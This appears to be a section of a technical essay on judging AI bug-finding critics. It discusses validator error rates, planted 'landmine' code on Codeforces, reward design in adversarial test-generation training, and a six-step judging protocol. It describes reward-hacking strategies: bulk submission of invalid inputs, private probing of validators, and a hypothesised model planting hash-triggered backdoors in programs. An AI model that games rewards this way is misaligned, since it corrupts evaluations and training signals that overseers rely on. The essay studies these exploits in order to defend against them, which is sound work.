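Suppose a validator wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid inputs, and a critic submits 10,000 independent ones. About 10 will get through, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{10000} \approx 0.99995.$$

After 693 attempts, the critic has an even chance of getting an invalid input accepted. Keeping that chance down to 1% over 10,000 attempts requires a validator that wrongly accepts at most about one invalid input in a million.

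The program may still correctly handle an invalid input that the validator accepts. If one in five of these inputs makes the program fail, the critic would average two false wins per 10,000 attempts, with an 86% chance of at least one.

This calculation treats the validator's errors as random, but real validators fail on whole classes of input. Suppose someone tests the validator that ignores order on 1,000 invalid inputs, of which 999 have formatting errors and one is unsorted. It catches the 999, so its measured error rate is 1 in 1,000. A critic who reads its code will see that it never compares neighbouring elements, and can get an unsorted input past it on the first attempt. The measured rate depends on the tester's choice of inputs, and the critic will choose different ones.

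Limiting the number of submissions doesn't solve this problem. A critic with copies of the validator and the programs can try millions of inputs privately and submit only the one that works. Keeping the validator secret makes that harder, but it also prevents honest critics from checking their inputs, and a critic can still learn something about the rules from every rejection. It is safer to assume that the critic will study the validator and to attack it in the same way before using it, as Shi and colleagues did with CodeHacker.

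### Failures planted in programs

A critic can earn a reward dishonestly even when its input is valid and the program is wrong. While building REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found 21 submissions, 6% of those left at that stage, in which programmers had deliberately inserted a failure. Each program gave a wrong answer only when the input contained one unlikely constant. They suggest the programmers were perhaps baiting hackers, who can earn extra points. An expert found the planted code by reading the submissions, and most of it was easy to recognise.

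Codeforces users have described similar programs. *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?* (Zaoly, 2023) shows one from a Division 4 round. The program compares words with "codeforces", but prints −1 and stops if the word is "xxxxxxxxxx". The official tests didn't include that word, and a hacker then used it as a test. Zaoly suspects that one person submitted the faulty program from a second account and collected 100 points for breaking it from a main account.

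Anyone can see the planted code, but the evidence that one person used both accounts is weaker. Hackers can read the programs they attack, so a stranger could have spotted the word too. The supposed motive is also doubtful here, because Division 4 hacks earn no points, according to the reply mentioned earlier. SakibSibly (2023), in *Vulnerability in the Hacking system of Codeforces!*, reports many such hacks and a successful simulation of the trick in a contest. The planted programs came from unrated accounts and the hackers had low ratings, which fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it.

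None of the judge's tools can prevent this abuse, because the input is valid and the program really is wrong. But the win isn't evidence that the critic is good at finding faults. Taking points from the program's author doesn't help if the author is using a throwaway account. To measure a critic's skill, the judge therefore has to use programs from people or models with no stake in the critic's success.

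### What adversarial training rewards

Researchers now train models to write tests by having them compete with models that write programs. The effect of this training on invalid inputs depends on what earns the reward.

In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a problem and a faulty program, and asked for an input and its expected output. They compared this expected output with a trusted program's output. The table shows results for two versions of the reward, as percentages of all tests. An input "separates" the faulty and trusted programs if they give different outputs.

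| What earned the reward | Expected output was correct | Input separated the programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct expected output and, separately, an input that separates the programs | 44.7 | 62.6 | 30.1 |
| Only a test that does both | 67.7 | 47.5 | 29.7 |

Rewarding separation alone produced many more separating inputs but hardly any more usable tests. Li, Dai and colleagues explain that inputs which expose bugs are often corner cases, whose outputs are hard for the model to predict. Invalid inputs may also have contributed, because the reward does not check validity separately. A trusted program will often print something for an invalid input. On [30, 20, 40], for example, the left-to-right scan prints 1, so a test that expects 1 would count as correct. The percentages do not measure how often this happened.

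The researchers then made the opponent harder to beat by having a second model write programs until one passed the current test but failed the full test suite. These programs were ordinary attempts at the problem. Asking for deliberately faulty ones would have taken less computation, but the researchers worried that the test writer would learn to detect artificial bugs. With the larger of their two models, the harder opponent raised the share of usable tests from 34% to 37%. But allowing 30 attempts to find a harder program instead of 10 lowered the share of correct expected outputs from 74% to 71%.

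*Code-A1* (2026) also trains a test writer against a program writer. One part of the test writer's reward is the share of its tests that are valid, and another depends on how much harder the tests are than those that caused earlier failures. According to the paper, too much weight on validity encourages trivial tests, and too little risks invalid ones. A judge can avoid part of this trade-off by rewarding a failure only when the input is valid, as in ARBITER's staged reward.

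*Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) describes a contest without a specification. One model, Alice, receives a Python program and must write a variant and supply an input on which the two behave differently. A second model, Bob, sees both programs and wins by finding any such input. In the paper's worked example, the original Fibonacci function returns 0 for −1, while the variant calls itself until Python stops it. This proves that the programs differ, but whether the variant is wrong depends on whether the task allows negative numbers, which the game doesn't check.

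Even this simpler contest needs input checks. An early version of the program that ran the game did not reject inputs that were invalid for the original program. It also checked whether outputs were the same object in memory, so two separate lists with equal contents could count as different. Some of the training examples therefore showed no real difference in behaviour.

A model trained on this data appeared to improve from 2.8% to 7.4% on a test of understanding unusual Python code. After the researchers corrected the error and retrained the model, it scored 2.5%. The version of the paper submitted for review had reported the 7.4% score. Nobody has shown that Alice exploited the error, and the researchers didn't measure the two bugs separately, but invalid inputs did enter training unnoticed. Miceli Barone and colleagues argue that a judge based on running code stays sound however strong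 the players become, but this holds only if the code that runs the game is correct.

They also predict that Alice might learn to choose a secret phrase, compute its cryptographic hash (a number that is easy to calculate from the phrase but practically impossible to reverse), and write a program that misbehaves only when its input has that hash. Alice would know the phrase, but Bob would have no practical way to find it. The models in the experiment could not run code to compute such a hash. The proposed remedy is to reward Alice for problems that Bob can solve about 30% of the time, so that impossible ones earn less. The same trick would strengthen the suspected Codeforces fraud, because only an accomplice who knew the phrase could break the program.

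*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for solving contest problems in which an agent called the Hacker attacks each program before submission. The agent's prompts require it to make an input satisfy the format and the validator before trying to make it damaging. If the validator rejects an input, the agent has to fix the problem while keeping the purpose of the attack.

The system also scores each round of attacks and uses the score to decide which kind of attack to try next. The score is

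$$0.20\,g_{\text{valid}} + 0.55\,g_{\text{break}} + 0.25\,g_{\text{sev}},$$

minus a penalty for attack programs that don't compile. Here $g_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of inputs that are valid, $g_{\text{break}}$ is the share of the *valid* inputs that break the program, and $g_{\text{sev}}$ is the average severity of the failures. A wrong answer has severity 0.5 and a crash has severity 1. If none of the inputs is valid, the score is −0.6 or lower. For a round of ten inputs, the formula gives:

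| Result of the round | Score |
|---|---|
| No valid inputs | −0.60 |
| Ten valid inputs, none breaks the program | 0.20 |
| Ten valid inputs, one causes a wrong answer | 0.38 |
| One valid input, which causes a wrong answer | 0.70 |

The last round scores highest even though nine of its inputs were invalid, because $g_{\text{break}}$ ignores invalid inputs. As long as one input is valid, the other nine can lower the score by at most 0.18. The scoring penalizes complete failure but hardly discourages a critic from mixing many invalid inputs with a few good ones, so the prompts and the validator have to discourage this.

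On programs with known official verdicts, the Hacker alone rejected 7% to 10% of those the official judge had accepted. Some of these rejections may be correct, because official tests miss bugs. The team counted its tests as stronger than the official ones on a disputed problem only if more than 10% of a pool of accepted programs failed them and a person confirmed that the inputs were valid and the expected outputs correct. Only 9% to 11% of the problems disputed by the Hacker alone met both conditions. The rest may still have involved valid inputs, because a bug that affects a single accepted program cannot reach the 10% threshold.

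WEDGE's consensus filter would treat the same disagreement as a sign that the input was invalid, so a person still has to compare the input with the problem statement.

In each Solvita run, the same model attacks the programs and writes the validator and reference solution. Li, Tian and colleagues found that the system sometimes approved a reference solution with a subtle bug and then rewarded programs for reproducing the bug. Similarly, if the model misreads the precondition in the same way when attacking programs and when writing the validator, the validator could fail to catch the error.

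### A protocol for judging a critic's input

The safeguards work best in a fixed order, with the automatic steps before any that need a person.

1. **Fix the rules before the critic sees the programs.** The judge settles the specification, input grammar, validator, checker, compiler, machine and resource limits. This stops anyone from adjusting a rule to help or harm a particular program. The critic should not write these tools, and neither should another copy of the same model. The cost is that someone must do this work for every task, even if no dispute arises. If the judge later finds a mistake in the tools, the fair response is to correct it and judge every affected program again.

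2. **Validate the input before running anything.** This keeps [30, 20, 40] away from `leftmost`. For a promise the validator cannot check, the judge can require a proof, at the cost of losing valid witnesses for which the critic has none. A second validator also helps. If each wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid inputs and their errors are independent, only one in a million will get past both. Validators written from the same misreading will not achieve this, and each new validator may also reject some valid inputs.

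3. **Replay the input on the judge's own machine.** This prevents a critic from inventing an output or relying on one lucky run. The judge decides the number of runs in advance and accepts a difference only if it recurs every time or a sanitizer reports an undefined operation. A correct program that times out in 1% of runs will do so three times in a row about once in a million attempts, if the delays are independent. The extra runs take computation, and the judge may miss real faults that appear only occasionally. Miceli Barone and colleagues chose a random time limit between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds for each run, to stop Alice from tuning a program to a fixed limit. But a program that takes four seconds then passes or fails by chance, so a judge who uses random limits should leave a wide margin above the expected running time.

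4. **Check each output against the specification.** A checker protects a correct program whose answer differs from the reference solution's. Writing one takes time, and a faulty checker creates new ways to win. If the reference solution itself fails on the input, the judge should investigate the tools before giving a verdict on either program.

5. **Send the remaining disputes to a reading fixed in advance, or to a person.** An author who calls an input out of scope must name the written condition that it breaks. A critic must likewise identify the requirement that the output violates. The person deciding should not know which program produced which output. This step limits both invented preconditions and opportunistic readings, but it uses the judge's scarcest resource, so each side needs a limit on the number of disputes it can raise.

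6. **Make invalid claims costly.** Without a penalty, a critic loses nothing by submitting inputs in bulk and hoping that one gets through.

Limiting all attempts, rather than only disputes, would also weaken honest critics, who find many more real faults when they can try repeatedly, as Gemini did on UOJ-Bench. But repeated attempts also help a critic get past the validator. If the validator wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid inputs, a critic that submits 100 independent invalid inputs has about a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted.

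Even a small penalty stops blind guessing. Suppose a win earns 100 points, and every invalid input that gets through makes the program fail. With no penalty, submitting 10,000 invalid inputs to the validator with the 1 in 1,000 error rate earns about 1,000 points. If each rejection deducts one point, the same strategy loses about 9,000.

A larger penalty for invalid inputs can discourage critics from submitting honest evidence. On Codeforces, a successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50. Suppose a critic thinks an input has a 60% chance of being valid and, if valid, a 50% chance of breaking the program. With no penalty for invalid inputs, submitting it gains 15 points on average. If an invalid input loses 50 points, submitting it loses 5 on average, so the critic will not report the possible bug. Letting critics test inputs on the validator first would reduce this problem,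 but would also help anyone looking for gaps in the validator.

No penalty for rejected inputs will deter a critic who searches privately and submits only inputs that the validator accepts. Someone also has to examine a sample of the wins. If a person checks one win in ten and always recognises an invalid input, the fine for a false win must exceed 900 points to outweigh the 100 points that the critic keeps the other nine times. The judge can also reward critics for reporting gaps in the validator. If this reward is at least as large as the reward for a win, a critic can earn as much by reporting a gap as by using it once. The judge can then repair the validator before anyone uses the gap against other programs.
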